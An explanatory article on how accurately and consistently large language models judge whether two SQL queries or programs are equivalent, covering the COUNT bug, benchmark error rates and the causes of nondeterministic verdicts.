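# How reliable are large language models as judges of whether two queries or programs are equivalent?

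## What is a model asked to decide when it judges equivalence?

Two database queries, or two programs, are equivalent when they do the same thing, even if their text differs. Checking equivalence is an old problem in computer science, and in the last few years people have begun to use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to do it. Someone puts both pieces of code into a prompt, asks whether they are equivalent, and takes the model's reply as the answer. A model used this way is a judge. Its answer for a pair, "equivalent" or "not equivalent", is a verdict, and each call of the judge on a pair is a run.

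Much of the research concerns SQL, the standard language for retrieving data from databases that store it in tables. An SQL query describes the rows a user wants, such as every customer in Leeds with an unpaid order, and the database system determines how to fetch them. The same request can usually be written in many ways, and quite a few people need to know whether two queries are equivalent.

Developers of text-to-SQL systems, which turn a question in plain English into a query, grade each machine-written query against a reference query. They usually use an execution check, which runs both queries on test data and compares the results, but this can pass a wrong query if the data happen not to expose the mistake. Teachers who mark SQL exercises do much the same job with students' queries. Developers of query optimizers, the components that rewrite a query into a faster form, need to be sure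 that a rewrite never changes the answer. Language models now propose such rewrites too. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* (2026), a theoretical paper from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, cites an industrial study in which about a third of more than 3,100 model-written rewrites of production queries returned different results from the originals. Outside databases, equivalence matters to programmers who restructure old code, speed it up or translate it into another language, as Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *EquiBench*, a set of 2,400 program pairs for testing models.

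### Semantic equivalence and the COUNT bug

The strict standard is semantic equivalence. Two queries are semantically equivalent if they return the same result on every possible database with the given schema. A schema lists the tables and columns, along with rules such as "no two parts share a number". Two programs are semantically equivalent if they produce the same output on every valid input. A single database or input on which the results differ, called a counterexample, proves that the two are not equivalent.

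The best-known counterexample in the SQL literature comes from an optimization that Won Kim proposed in 1982. Kim rewrote nested queries, which contain one query inside another, because a system could reread the inner table for every row of the outer one. *Optimization of Nested SQL Queries Revisited* (Ganski and Wong, 1987) recounts one of Kim's examples, in which the rewrite cut disk page transfers from 3,050 to 615. In 1984, Werner Kiessling noticed that the rewritten query can return wrong results when the inner query counts rows.

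Suppose a warehouse wants the parts whose quantity on hand equals the number of shipments before day 10. With simplified names, the nested query reads:

```sql
SELECT p.part FROM parts p
WHERE p.on_hand = (SELECT COUNT(s.day) FROM supply s
                   WHERE s.part = p.part AND s.day < 10);
```

The rewrite counts the shipments of every part in advance, stores the counts in a temporary table, and joins that table to the parts:

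```sql
WITH counts AS (
  SELECT s.part, COUNT(s.day) AS n FROM supply s
  WHERE s.day < 10 GROUP BY s.part)
SELECT p.part FROM parts p
JOIN counts c ON c.part = p.part
WHERE p.on_hand = c.n;
```

Suppose a database has a single part, number 9, with quantity 0, and an empty supply table. The nested query counts 0 shipments for part 9, which equals the quantity on hand, so it returns 9. The grouped query starts from the supply table, which has no rows and therefore no groups, so the temporary table is empty and the join returns nothing. *Database Research needs an Abstract Relational Query Language* (2025) uses this one-row database to show the same difference. No smaller database would work, because both queries return nothing on an empty one.

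A part doesn't have to be missing from the supply table to trigger the bug. In the data that Ganski and Wong took from Kiessling, with a cutoff at the start of 1980, the part that goes missing has a shipment, only a late one:

| Part | Quantity on hand | Shipments before 1980 | Nested query | Grouped query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 2 | omits it | omits it |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | returns it | returns it |
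| 8 | 0 | 0 (one in 1983) | returns it | omits it |

Ganski and Wong's repair is an outer join, which keeps every part and fills the gaps with NULL, SQL's marker for a missing value. The repaired query must apply `COUNT` to a column, which skips NULLs and gives the correct 0, because `COUNT(*)` counts the padded row and gives 1. *Database Research needs an Abstract Relational Query Language* adds that the repaired query is right only if part numbers are unique; otherwise it needs a further step to remove duplicates. So a judge of this family of queries has to distinguish the two forms of `COUNT` and know whether part numbers are unique, which neither query specifies.

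### Practical equivalence

Many users who ask for shipping dates would not mind also getting a count, even though the extra column makes the two outputs differ on almost any database. Researchers have therefore defined a looser standard under several names (pragmatic, relaxed, weak). Two queries are practically equivalent if they give the user the same useful information, even if their outputs differ somewhat. Semantically equivalent queries always meet this standard because their outputs are identical, but practically equivalent queries are not always semantically equivalent.

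Papers differ in how loosely they define equivalence. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *LLM-SQL-Solver*, ask whether the outputs convey the same meaningful information to the intended user, regardless of format or extra detail. One of the worked examples they gave their judge treats a query for players' countries of birth as equivalent to one for their cities of birth, because both are about birthplace. Zeng, Ma and colleagues (2025), writing at Microsoft with business software in mind, call two queries weakly equivalent in *Taming SQL Complexity* if they will most likely return the same results on the data people actually have, or if a trivial edit, such as renaming a column, would make them semantically equivalent. The two birthplace queries would probably fail that test, since a list of countries rarely matches a list of cities.

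The COUNT bug pair shows how much the strict and loose standards can differ. As Part 9 explains, the queries are not semantically equivalent, however many other databases they agree on. Zhao and colleagues accept this and say a query engine should fix the bug at once. They still classify the pair as practically equivalent, reasoning that since even experienced experts overlooked the difference, people probably judge queries by the looser standard.

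That inference is weak, because an expert who misses a difference has not decided that it is unimportant. The warehouse manager who asked for the list would surely want to know that it left out every part with no stock and no shipments. A better argument for calling the pair practically equivalent would be that zero-stock parts are rare or don't interest the person asking, which depends on the warehouse.

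Semantic equivalence has a correct answer even when nobody can find it, but practical equivalence, the looser standard, depends only on people's opinions, which differ. Zhao and colleagues had at least three SQL experts label each of 70 pairs and took the majority view. In one pair, both queries looked up the airport "Alton", one by name and the other by airport code. Two experts called the queries different, and one called them the same because both were meant to find where Alton is. A model that agreed with the lone expert would be marked wrong only because the majority disagreed.

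### Why no algorithm can settle every pair

No algorithm can correctly decide semantic equivalence for every pair of SQL queries or every pair of programs, so an exact checker cannot fully replace the judge.

For SQL, the argument rests on a theorem about first-order logic, the logic of "for every", "there is", "and", "or" and "not". Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can take an arbitrary first-order sentence and determine whether some finite structure makes it true. In the words of *The umbilical cord of finite model theory* (2023), finite satisfiability "is not decidable". *Trakhtenbrot's Theorem in Coq* (2021) notes that the standard proof turns the question of whether a given program ever stops (the halting problem) into a question about such sentences. A database is a finite structure, and SQL can express these sentences. A small part of SQL is enough, as long as it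 can express "not", for instance through NOT EXISTS, which tests that a subquery returns no rows.

For any first-order sentence, we can write a query that returns a row exactly on those databases where the sentence is true. This query is equivalent to one that never returns anything if and only if no finite database makes the sentence true. A program that decided equivalence for every pair of queries could therefore decide whether any given first-order sentence is true in some finite database, which Trakhtenbrot proved impossible.

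For ordinary programs, equivalence is undecidable because deciding it would solve the halting problem. Given any program P, write a program A that takes a number n, runs P for n steps, and prints 1 if P has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. Let B be a program that always prints 0. A and B both finish on every input, and they are equivalent exactly when P never stops. Running tests does not remove this difficulty. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025), which introduces another benchmark of program pairs, notes that a test suite covers a finite sample of what may be infinitely many inputs.

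If two queries differ, a computer can still establish this by checking all finite databases, smallest first, until it reaches a counterexample. *The recognizability of sets of graphs is a robust property* makes this observation for first-order formulas generally. If the queries are equivalent, the search never ends. Formal proof cannot settle all of these cases either, because Trakhtenbrot's theorem also rules out any proof system that covers every statement true in all finite structures. A correct verdict of "not equivalent" can therefore always come with a database on which anyone can run both queries and see them differ, while any given proof system will lack proofs for some correct verdicts of "equivalent".

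Equivalence becomes decidable when the query language is restricted. The classic case is conjunctive queries, which join tables and keep the rows that match, without negation or aggregation. If two such queries both remove duplicates with DISTINCT and are not equivalent, they disagree on some database with no more rows than the larger query has table references. There are only finitely many databases that small, up to a renaming of values, so a program can try them all. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* extends the idea to queries that remove duplicates in one place and keep them in another. In its opening example, one query lists each VIP customer's name once and another lists it once per customer. These agree on every one-row database but differ on a two-row database in which two VIP customers share a name. The paper proves that if two queries of this kind are not equivalent, they differ on some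 database of at most 2^w × |Q| rows, where |Q| is the number of table references in the larger query and w is the largest number of columns in any one table reference whose values affect how often a row repeats. The result does not cover aggregation, so it does not cover the COUNT bug. Provers, programs that try to establish equivalence by formal reasoning, also cover only part of the language and give no answer for queries outside it.

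A language model, by contrast, accepts any pair and nearly always answers. With its randomness switched off, it is an algorithm, so it must be wrong on some pairs. But the queries people write for work or benchmarks are very different from encodings of the halting problem, and the errors that matter in practice have more ordinary causes.

### What the judge receives and returns

A minimal prompt, like the one Zhao and colleagues used, gives the two queries, then the schema with its keys, then the task. Zeng and colleagues list further parts, several of them optional. Their prompt names the application and the SQL dialect, and it can include results from running the queries and a few solved examples. Their templates also have a slot for the user's original question, which matters a lot for practical equivalence but should not matter for semantic equivalence.

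A full definition of equivalence is the easiest part of the prompt to leave out. Zhao and colleagues found that models often assumed a database ignores capitalization in text. That is the default in MySQL and SQL Server but not in SQLite, the system behind Spider, the text-to-SQL benchmark that supplied many of their queries. They added a sentence about capitalization to their semantic prompts. They also found that models treated a count of all rows and a count of the primary key, the column that identifies each row, as different. The counts can indeed differ in SQLite, which by default allows NULLs in that column, though many other systems forbid them. If a prompt doesn't specify such defaults, more than one answer can be correct, and this may explain some of a judge's apparent errors or inconsistency.

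Equivalence also needs a careful definition when the pairs are programs. Li and colleagues put a definition in the prompt and vary it with the kind of code. For programs that run on graphics processors, outputs must match except for rounding errors. For fragments of machine code, only certain named registers have to match. Solutions to programming contest problems are compared only on inputs that the problem statement allows. For their C programs, the internal state must agree at every corresponding point of the execution, which is stricter than requiring equal output.

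The model's reply can be a single word, but it often includes more. In one of the Microsoft templates, the model writes a line of reasoning and then "equivalent" or "not equivalent". Another uses a scale of equivalent, minor difference, significant difference and not equivalent, plus an option for undetermined cases. To turn the scale into a yes-or-no verdict, someone has to decide whether "minor difference" counts as equivalent. If it does, the judge is measuring something close to practical equivalence, even if the prompt specifies semantic equivalence.

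### Repeatability and accuracy

A model may give different verdicts on the same pair, even with the same prompt and settings. Repeatability is whether the judge gives the same verdict again, and accuracy is whether the verdict is correct. The table shows ten hypothetical runs of four different judges on the COUNT bug pair, for which the correct verdict under the semantic standard is "not equivalent".

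| Judge's behaviour on the pair | Right verdicts in ten runs | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Stable and right | 10 | right |
| Stable and wrong | 0 | wrong |
| Unstable but mostly right | 8 | right |
| Unstable and mostly wrong | 3 | wrong |

Someone who doesn't know the right answer can't tell a judge that is consistently right from one that is consistently wrong, because each gives the same verdict on all ten runs. A wrong verdict that the judge gives on most runs is a persistent error, and a majority vote over the runs doesn't correct it.

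The instability rate is the share of pairs on which repeated runs do not all give the same verdict. Zeng and colleagues report the complement, which they call stability. An instability rate means little without the number of runs. If a judge has a 90% chance of being right on every pair, independently on each run, three runs will disagree on 27% of pairs (1 − 0.9³ − 0.1³) and ten runs will disagree on 65%.

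A model can be inaccurate in two ways: false acceptance, which means judging a non-equivalent pair equivalent, and false rejection, which means judging an equivalent pair non-equivalent. Which is worse depends on the use. False acceptance is worse for an optimizer, because a bad rewrite gives users wrong answers without warning, while an optimizer that rejects a good rewrite only runs more slowly. For their business applications, however, Zeng and colleagues would rather accept a query with a small flaw than reject a useful one.

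Here is an invented test set of 100 pairs:

| | Verdict "equivalent" | Verdict "not equivalent" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent pairs | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Non-equivalent pairs | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

The judge is right on 86 of the 100 pairs, an accuracy of 86%. It rejects 4 of the 80 equivalent pairs, a false rejection rate of 5%, and accepts 10 of the 20 non-equivalent pairs, a false acceptance rate of 50%. It does no better than random guessing on the non-equivalent pairs, but its overall accuracy is still high because most of the pairs are equivalent. Real test sets can be similarly uneven. Zeng and colleagues labelled 77 pairs by hand from Dataverse, a Microsoft data platform, and 56 were equivalent, so a judge that always answered "equivalent" would have scored 73%.

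Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares p_o, the agreement observed between two raters, with p_e, the agreement to expect by chance if each kept their own proportion of answers but gave them out at random:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

In the invented set, the two raters are the judge and the true labels, and p_o is 0.86. By chance, the judge's answer and the true label would both be "equivalent" with probability 0.80 × 0.86 = 0.688 and both be "not equivalent" with probability 0.20 × 0.14 = 0.028, so p_e is 0.716. Kappa is then 0.144 / 0.284, or about 0.51, which is roughly halfway from chance (0) to perfect agreement (1). The judge that always answers "equivalent" has 80% accuracy on this set and a kappa of 0.

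Kappa still depends on the mix of pairs. With equal numbers of equivalent and non-equivalent pairs, the same two error rates would give an accuracy of 72.5% and a kappa of 0.45. What kappa measures also depends on who the two raters are. It measures accuracy if a judge is compared with correct labels. If the judge is compared with a human expert, it measures agreement with that expert, which may be the best measure available for practical equivalence. If two runs of one judge are compared, it measures only repeatability, so a judge that made the same mistakes both times would get the maximum score of 1.

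## How often is a single verdict right, and in which direction does it err?

Several models have answered "equivalent" for almost every pair. Singh and Bedathur (2024), in *Can the Rookies Cut the Tough Cookie?*, built a test set called SQLEquiQuest from students' answers to five take-home questions in a university database course. Teaching assistants ran each answer and the instructors' reference query on a large database designed to cover edge cases, and labelled the pair equivalent if the results matched. This gave 307 equivalent and 192 non-equivalent pairs. Five models then judged the pairs from a basic prompt containing the schema and the two queries. In the table below, the first row is a hypothetical judge that always answers "equivalent", and the last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

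| Judge | Right on equivalent pairs | Right on non-equivalent pairs | Overall accuracy | Average of the two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "equivalent" | 100% | 0% | 61.5% | 50.0% |
| Code Llama 7B | 99.3% | 0.0% | 61.1% | 49.7% |
| Code Llama 13B | 99.7% | 5.7% | 63.5% | 52.7% |
| Gemini-Pro | 98.4% | 8.3% | 63.7% | 53.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98.7% | 12.0% | 65.3% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4 | 71.0% | 45.8% | 61.3% | 58.4% |

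GPT-3.5 has the highest overall accuracy, and GPT-4 scores slightly below a judge that always gives the same verdict without reading the queries. Yet GPT-4 caught 88 of the 192 wrong answers, and GPT-3.5 caught only 23. Averaging a judge's accuracy on right answers and on wrong answers is fairer, and it puts GPT-4 first and gives the constant judge 50%. But the average still doesn't show whether a judge tends to accept wrong answers or reject right ones, so anyone using the judge needs both accuracies. *ScratchLens* (2026), which compares programs in Scratch, the block-based language for beginners, counts false acceptances separately because each one certifies a defective program as correct.

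A test set with only one class can give misleading scores. Singh and Bedathur also used 232 pairs from Apache Calcite, a query optimizer, all of them equivalent. Code Llama 13B accepted 99.1% of these and GPT-4 only 69.0%, which they found surprising. On another of their test sets, Code Llama 13B rejected just one of 189 non-equivalent pairs, so its high Calcite score reflects a tendency to label nearly everything equivalent.

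The direction of GPT-4's errors also changed with the question. On the easiest question, it rejected 34 of 102 correct answers and accepted none of the eight wrong ones. On the hardest, which asked students to build a graph and find a path of a given length, it accepted nine of ten correct answers and 45 of 59 wrong ones, so 83% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

In a related task, the judge decides whether a single implementation is correct given a description of what the function should do, with no reference program to compare. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4-turbo, the best of the eight judges tested, accepted half of the wrong implementations. GPT-4's false acceptance rate when judging equivalence on the student SQL was similar, at 54%.

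### A small test on business queries

GPT-4 seemed to do much better on Microsoft's Dataverse queries. Zeng and colleagues published precision and recall figures that correspond to GPT-4 accepting 42 of 47 equivalent pairs and rejecting 9 of 11 non-equivalent pairs. These total 58 pairs, but their hand-labelled set has 77.

Eleven pairs are too few to establish much about false acceptance. The judge accepted two of them, or 18%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 2% to 52%. This is consistent with a judge that almost never accepts a bad query and with one that accepts half of them, as GPT-4 did with the students. The estimate of the false rejection rate, 5 of 47, is somewhat more precise, with an interval of 4% to 23%. Both rates may understate how often a single verdict is wrong, because the Microsoft system compares the queries' text first and by default calls the model three times.

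After several rounds of changes, Zeng and colleagues reached 100% precision and recall on the original Dataverse data. Because they had already been testing on those pairs, this is weak evidence about new queries. A larger synthetic set, with 80 equivalent and 80 non-equivalent pairs, better shows which way the system errs. An early version using GPT-4o accepted 61% of the equivalent pairs in this set and rejected 90% of the others, so it mostly erred by rejecting equivalent pairs. In many of its mistakes, it failed to match a subquery with the equivalent join. A revised version, with new prompting and a step that rewrites subqueries, accepted 95% of the equivalent pairs and rejected 84% of the others, so it erred more often by accepting non-equivalent pairs.

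### Equivalent programs that look different

For programs, the 2025 results lean more towards false rejection. *EquiBench* has 400 pairs in each of six categories, half of them equivalent, so a constant answer scores exactly 50%. Automated tools or contest results supply the labels:

| Code | Equivalent pairs | Non-equivalent pairs | Accuracy of o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | A tool deletes code that has no effect | A tool deletes code that has an effect | 68.8% |
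| CUDA, for graphics processors | A compiler arranges the same calculation in two ways | The programs perform different calculations | 59.0% |
| x86-64 machine code | An optimizer's rewrite passes formal verification | The rewrite fails a test | 84.5% |
| Python contest solutions (three categories) | Two accepted solutions, a solution with renamed variables, or both changes at once | One accepted solution and one with wrong answers | 83.2% to 88.2% |

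OpenAI's o3-mini was the best of 17 models, with 78.0% accuracy overall, against an average of 62.8%. On CUDA, o3-mini accepted 27.5% of the equivalent pairs and rejected 90.5% of the non-equivalent ones. GPT-4o accepted none of the 200 equivalent CUDA pairs and still scored 49.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best CUDA score, 62.3%, and its errors were split almost evenly between equivalent and non-equivalent pairs.

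*EquiBench* attributes the false rejections to compiler restructuring, which reorders loops and moves data into faster memory, making two equivalent programs look very different. Its non-equivalent CUDA pairs come from different calculations, so a judge can reject them correctly just by noticing that they look different. High accuracy on those pairs is therefore poor evidence that the model can find a bug.

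One of their experiments supports this. They took an equivalent CUDA pair that o3-mini had judged correctly and made two broken versions, each by deleting a different synchronization call. These calls make parallel threads wait for one another, and without them some threads can read data before others have finished writing it. The model accepted both broken versions as equivalent and corrected itself only after a hint that synchronization lines were missing. Two examples can't give an error rate, but they show that a model that usually rejects equivalent CUDA programs can still accept a broken one when the two texts are similar.

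In the C results, ten of the 17 models scored below 50%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 38.5%, which is too low to be chance on 400 pairs. On a balanced set, a model scores below 50% only if it says "equivalent" more often for the non-equivalent pairs than for the equivalent ones. A bias toward one answer can't cause this by itself, because giving the same answer every time scores 50%. Something about the deleted code apparently misled these models consistently.

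### Opposite leanings in different models

Most real comparisons involve code that people wrote, sometimes in different languages. For *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026) built PolyHuman, a dataset drawn from contest solutions in C++, Java and Python. They called two solutions equivalent if both passed all the tests for the same problem, and non-equivalent if one passed and the other failed. Nine models judged pairs drawn from 500 problems. The table averages their results on pairs whose two solutions are in different languages.

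| Judge | Right on equivalent pairs | Right on non-equivalent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 83% | 91% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 63% | 90% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 33% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 57% | 60% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 70% | 40% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 98% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99% | 2% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 1% |

Three of the nine models call almost every pair equivalent. Others reject too many pairs, and the two CodeLlama models, which differ mainly in size, err in opposite directions. Qwen2.5-Coder 14B has nearly equal error rates on equivalent and non-equivalent pairs, but it is right less than 60% of the time on each. OpenAI's o4-mini is the best of the nine and leans slightly towards rejection. It leans further that way within Python, where it is right on 80% of equivalent pairs and 93% of non-equivalent ones.

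Sun and colleagues found that each model had its own systematic bias within their test, but a model's bias does not always carry over to another test. Llama 3.1 8B accepted nearly every PolyHuman pair. In EquiBench, a version of the same model tuned for faster serving rejected nearly every pair of CUDA or machine-code programs, accepting only 1% to 2% of the equivalent ones. The code and the prompt differed between the two tests, and either could have caused the reversal. Someone who measures a judge's bias on Python therefore has little reason to expect the same bias on SQL.

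### Small edits

*LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* studies appearance in a more controlled way, by editing known programs to build a benchmark called CETBench. Its starting pairs include two copies of one correct program, two correct solutions written differently, and a correct solution beside an incorrect one. A script then applies one to five edits of seven kinds, such as renaming a variable, turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, or swapping the branches of an `if`. Each kind has a harmless form and a breaking form. For example, swapping the branches is harmless if the script also reverses the condition, but making only one of the two changes breaks the program. The original problem's tests confirm which edits were harmless.

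The table gives the share of correct verdicts. The first two columns use unedited pairs, and the last two start from identical copies.

| Judge | Two correct solutions, written differently | One correct, one incorrect | Copies with harmless edits | Copies with a breaking edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 100.0% | 0.2% | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 79.7% | 43.5% | 98.0% | 30.5% |
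| GPT-4o | 72.8% | 67.2% | 97.0% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 70.8% | 86.9% | 98.5% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.8% | 85.2% | 90.5% | 93.0% |

When two programs are nearly identical but one has been broken, the small models usually judge them equivalent. GPT-5.1 makes this mistake in only 7% of cases, less often than the older GPT-4o. But GPT-5.1 wrongly rejects almost half of the pairs in which two people correctly solved the same problem in different ways, a higher share than GPT-4o.

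Some of those rejections may be defensible. The CETBench prompt leaves out the problem description and asks whether the outputs match "for any input". Suppose a contest guarantees that a number is at least 1, and two accepted solutions give different results for 0. A judge that sees only the code has a good reason to reject the pair, even though the solutions are equivalent under the contest's rules. The test programs also come from only eight problems, so the thousands of pairs provide less independent evidence than the same number of pairs from many problems would.

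A single accuracy figure is a misleading measure of how the edits affected GPT-5.1. Its average over the categories rose from 84.7% before editing to 89.5% afterwards because the breaking edits had turned half of the equivalent pairs into non-equivalent ones, which the model judges more accurately. With the two classes weighted equally, accuracy fell slightly, to 83.9%.

Correct verdicts can also rest on bad reasoning. CETBench examined the models' explanations and found many cases where a model correctly rejected a pair containing a broken program but gave the wrong reason. The model blamed a harmless difference between the two algorithms and overlooked the edit that had broken one of the programs. It would presumably have rejected the pair even without the bug.

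### Difficulty, length and similarity

Judges are worse at telling equivalent pairs from non-equivalent ones when the problems are harder. On the easiest PolyHuman problems, o4-mini answers "yes" for 83.0% of equivalent pairs and 5.5% of non-equivalent pairs. On the hardest, it does so for 54.2% and 33.3%. The gap between the two rates, which would be zero if the verdict carried no information, shrinks from 77.5 percentage points to 20.9. If equivalent and non-equivalent pairs were equally common, accuracy would fall from about 89% to about 60%.

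The rise in false acceptance may partly come from the labels. Sun and colleagues count a program as incorrect if it fails for any reason, including running out of time or memory. A slow program that would eventually print the right answer is therefore labeled "non-equivalent" to a correct one, even though a judge told to consider only inputs and outputs should accept the pair. Such programs are probably more common on hard problems, where a naive method takes too long.

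On unedited CETBench pairs, GPT-4o instead became more likely to answer "not equivalent" as difficulty rose, whether or not the pair was equivalent. From the easiest level to the hardest, its acceptance of pairs of differently written correct solutions fell from 73% to about 10%, while its rejection of pairs with one incorrect solution rose from 67% to 95%. The gap between its acceptance rates for the two kinds of pair therefore shrank from 40 points to 5, though it recovered somewhat at the second-hardest level. On SQL pairs built from the Spider benchmark, by contrast, Singh and Bedathur found that GPT-4 accepted more wrong queries as the queries became more complex, while its accuracy on equivalent pairs hardly changed. Difficulty made verdicts less reliable in all three tests, but the direction of the added errors differed.

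Sun and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to about 3,000 verdicts and found that program length had no significant effect when difficulty, similarity, language and the true label were held fixed. On PolyHuman, o4-mini does accept more non-equivalent pairs as programs get longer, but longer programs also tend to solve harder problems.

In the regression, o4-mini was more likely to answer "yes" when two programs were similar, though the true label mattered far more. The researchers measured similarity mainly with CodeBLEU, a score that combines overlap in the programs' text with overlap in their structure. A higher score raised the odds of a "yes" by about 24% per unit on the regression's scale, whatever the true label. Similarity therefore makes o4-mini a little more likely to accept both equivalent programs and wrong ones. Grouping pairs by similarity gives correlations of up to 0.87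 with the share of "yes" answers, but averaging within groups removes most of the variation between pairs.

### What the errors look like

Sun and colleagues examined 72 PolyHuman pairs on which o4-mini's verdict repeatedly disagreed with the label, even when they asked it to reason step by step. The model was wrong in 55 cases. The largest group, 21 cases, involved a concrete detail of the code, such as how a variable changes inside a loop. In one of these, both programs collected the prime factors of numbers. The model recognized this shared plan but missed that only one program divided each number by the factors already found.

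In another 11 cases the model misunderstood a language feature. For example, one program relied on Java's `binarySearch`, which may return any matching position when a list contains duplicates, but the model assumed it would return a particular one. In 11 more cases the model recognized that the algorithms were similar but didn't compare what the programs would do.

The remaining 17 disagreements were not model errors. Thirteen came from problems that allow several valid answers, where two accepted programs can both be correct but print different outputs, so they are not strictly equivalent. In the other four, the model had found a real counterexample that the contest's tests had missed.

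Sun and colleagues describe all 17 as cases where the label was "equivalent" and the model's verdict of "not equivalent" was correct. Their sample contained 35 apparent false rejections, so nearly half were correct verdicts. The researchers looked only at cases where the model and the label disagreed, so this proportion doesn't apply to the whole dataset. But it suggests that the measured false rejection rates of good judges on contest code are too high, because some "equivalent" labels are wrong. The SQLEquiQuest labels, which rest on one database, could be wrong in the same way.

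### Newer models

Many of the figures above are now mainly of historical interest because newer models have replaced the ones tested. These include the student SQL results for GPT-4, Gemini-Pro and Code Llama, the Dataverse rates, and EquiBench's best score of 78.0%. None of the SQL figures here comes from a model released after 2024, so they don't show how accurate current models are on SQL. The GPT-4o and o3-mini results are also out of date as estimates of accuracy, but the way those models' errors depend on the test is still a useful warning.

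*CodeWalk* (2026) tested more recent models, GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3, in October. Its equivalence task combines one to ten pairs of components into two programs, which are equivalent if every component matches its counterpart. With one pair, GPT-5.6-Sol was right 98.8% of the time and Kimi-K3 95.3%. With ten, their accuracy fell to 72.3% and 73.3%, respectively.

Almost all of that decline came from false rejections. At ten components, both models still caught nearly every non-equivalent pair, but they accepted only 46% and 51% of the equivalent ones, down from more than 97%. Some decline is expected, because a judge can reject a pair after finding one difference but has to check every component before accepting it. But if a model independently accepted each matching component 97% of the time, it would accept all ten about 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰). The actual rates are well below that, so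 the models also seem to become more biased toward rejection as programs grow. The results for two and three components were too close to tell apart, so a test that stopped there would not have shown the decline.

*Functional Entropy* (2026) has evidence about false acceptance on model-written code. Its method sorts several answers to a programming task into groups by asking Gemini 2.5 Flash which are equivalent. Running the programs then showed whether Gemini had grouped any that behaved differently. With code from GPT-4o-mini, 96.1% of 616 groups on one benchmark and 93.1% of 303 on another contained only programs that behaved the same when run. These percentages aren't false acceptance rates, because a group may contain no mismatches just because the model wrote few programs that behaved differently. The check also can't detect false rejection, since two programs that agree on every test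 might still differ on some other input.

Sun and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash the 72 pairs on which o4-mini had repeatedly disagreed with the label. Opus agreed with the label on 36 pairs and Gemini on 31, while neither agreed with it on 24. These counts don't measure either model's accuracy, because the pairs were selected for o4-mini's failures and 17 of the labels were faulty. They do show that some of the mistakes were due to o4-mini itself, because another model judged the same pairs correctly from the same prompt.

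## Why does the same prompt produce different verdicts, and how often?

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software that runs it uses those scores to pick the next token. Two runs of the same prompt can differ because the software picks at random or because the scores come out slightly different.

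### Random sampling

Chatbots usually pick at random on purpose, which makes their writing less repetitive. The software first turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has score z_i, its probability is

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature, a setting that users can often choose. A high temperature brings the probabilities closer together, and a low one favours the token with the top score.

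Suppose a judge has to say in one word whether two queries are equivalent, and "yes" scores 2 while "no" scores 1. If all other tokens score too low to matter, the formula gives:

| Temperature | Chance of "yes" | Chance that three runs don't all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 59.0% |
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 31.5% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 2.0% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software instead takes the token with the highest score. People who want repeatable verdicts therefore tend to set the temperature to zero.

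A low temperature above zero helps much less when the scores are close. With scores of 2.0 for "yes" and 1.9 for "no", a temperature of 0.2 gives "yes" only 62% of the time, and three runs would give mixed verdicts about 70% of the time. Sampling therefore makes a judge unstable mainly on pairs where the two verdicts have similar scores.

### Temperature zero on a shared server

At temperature zero, the same scores always give the same token, so any remaining variation must come from the scores. The model computes the scores by adding many numbers, and computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because 0.1 + 10²⁰ is rounded to 10²⁰, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

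Splitting a sum into blocks can also change the result. If a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right, it gets 100, because it rounds 100.4 to 100 each time. If it adds the first two numbers, then the last two, and then combines the results, it gets 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101.

To use their hardware efficiently, servers process requests from many users together in batches, whose size varies with traffic. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which describes a widely used open-source program for running models, the batch size affects how the server's low-level routines divide up their sums. The judge's scores can therefore depend on how many other people are using the same server.

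Horace He argues, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that results vary because the load on the server, and hence the batch size, varies. This affects ordinary processors as well as graphics processors. Engineers had often blamed the order in which graphics processors add numbers. These processors do many calculations in parallel, and if each calculation adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition changes unpredictably. He accepts that this can happen but argues that it is rarely the cause, because a model's usual calculation of the next token contains no additions of that kind.

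Other users' requests can also affect which parts of a model process a prompt. Many large models contain a set of subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. Some systems limit how many tokens one expert can accept from a batch, so a token may miss its preferred expert because tokens from other requests have filled it. This changes the calculation itself, which can have a much larger effect than rounding. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) lists this as a possible cause of unstable verdicts, along with batch-dependent rounding and providers that spread requests across different generations of hardware. The paper measures only the resulting variation, because customers of a hosted model can't see which cause is responsible.

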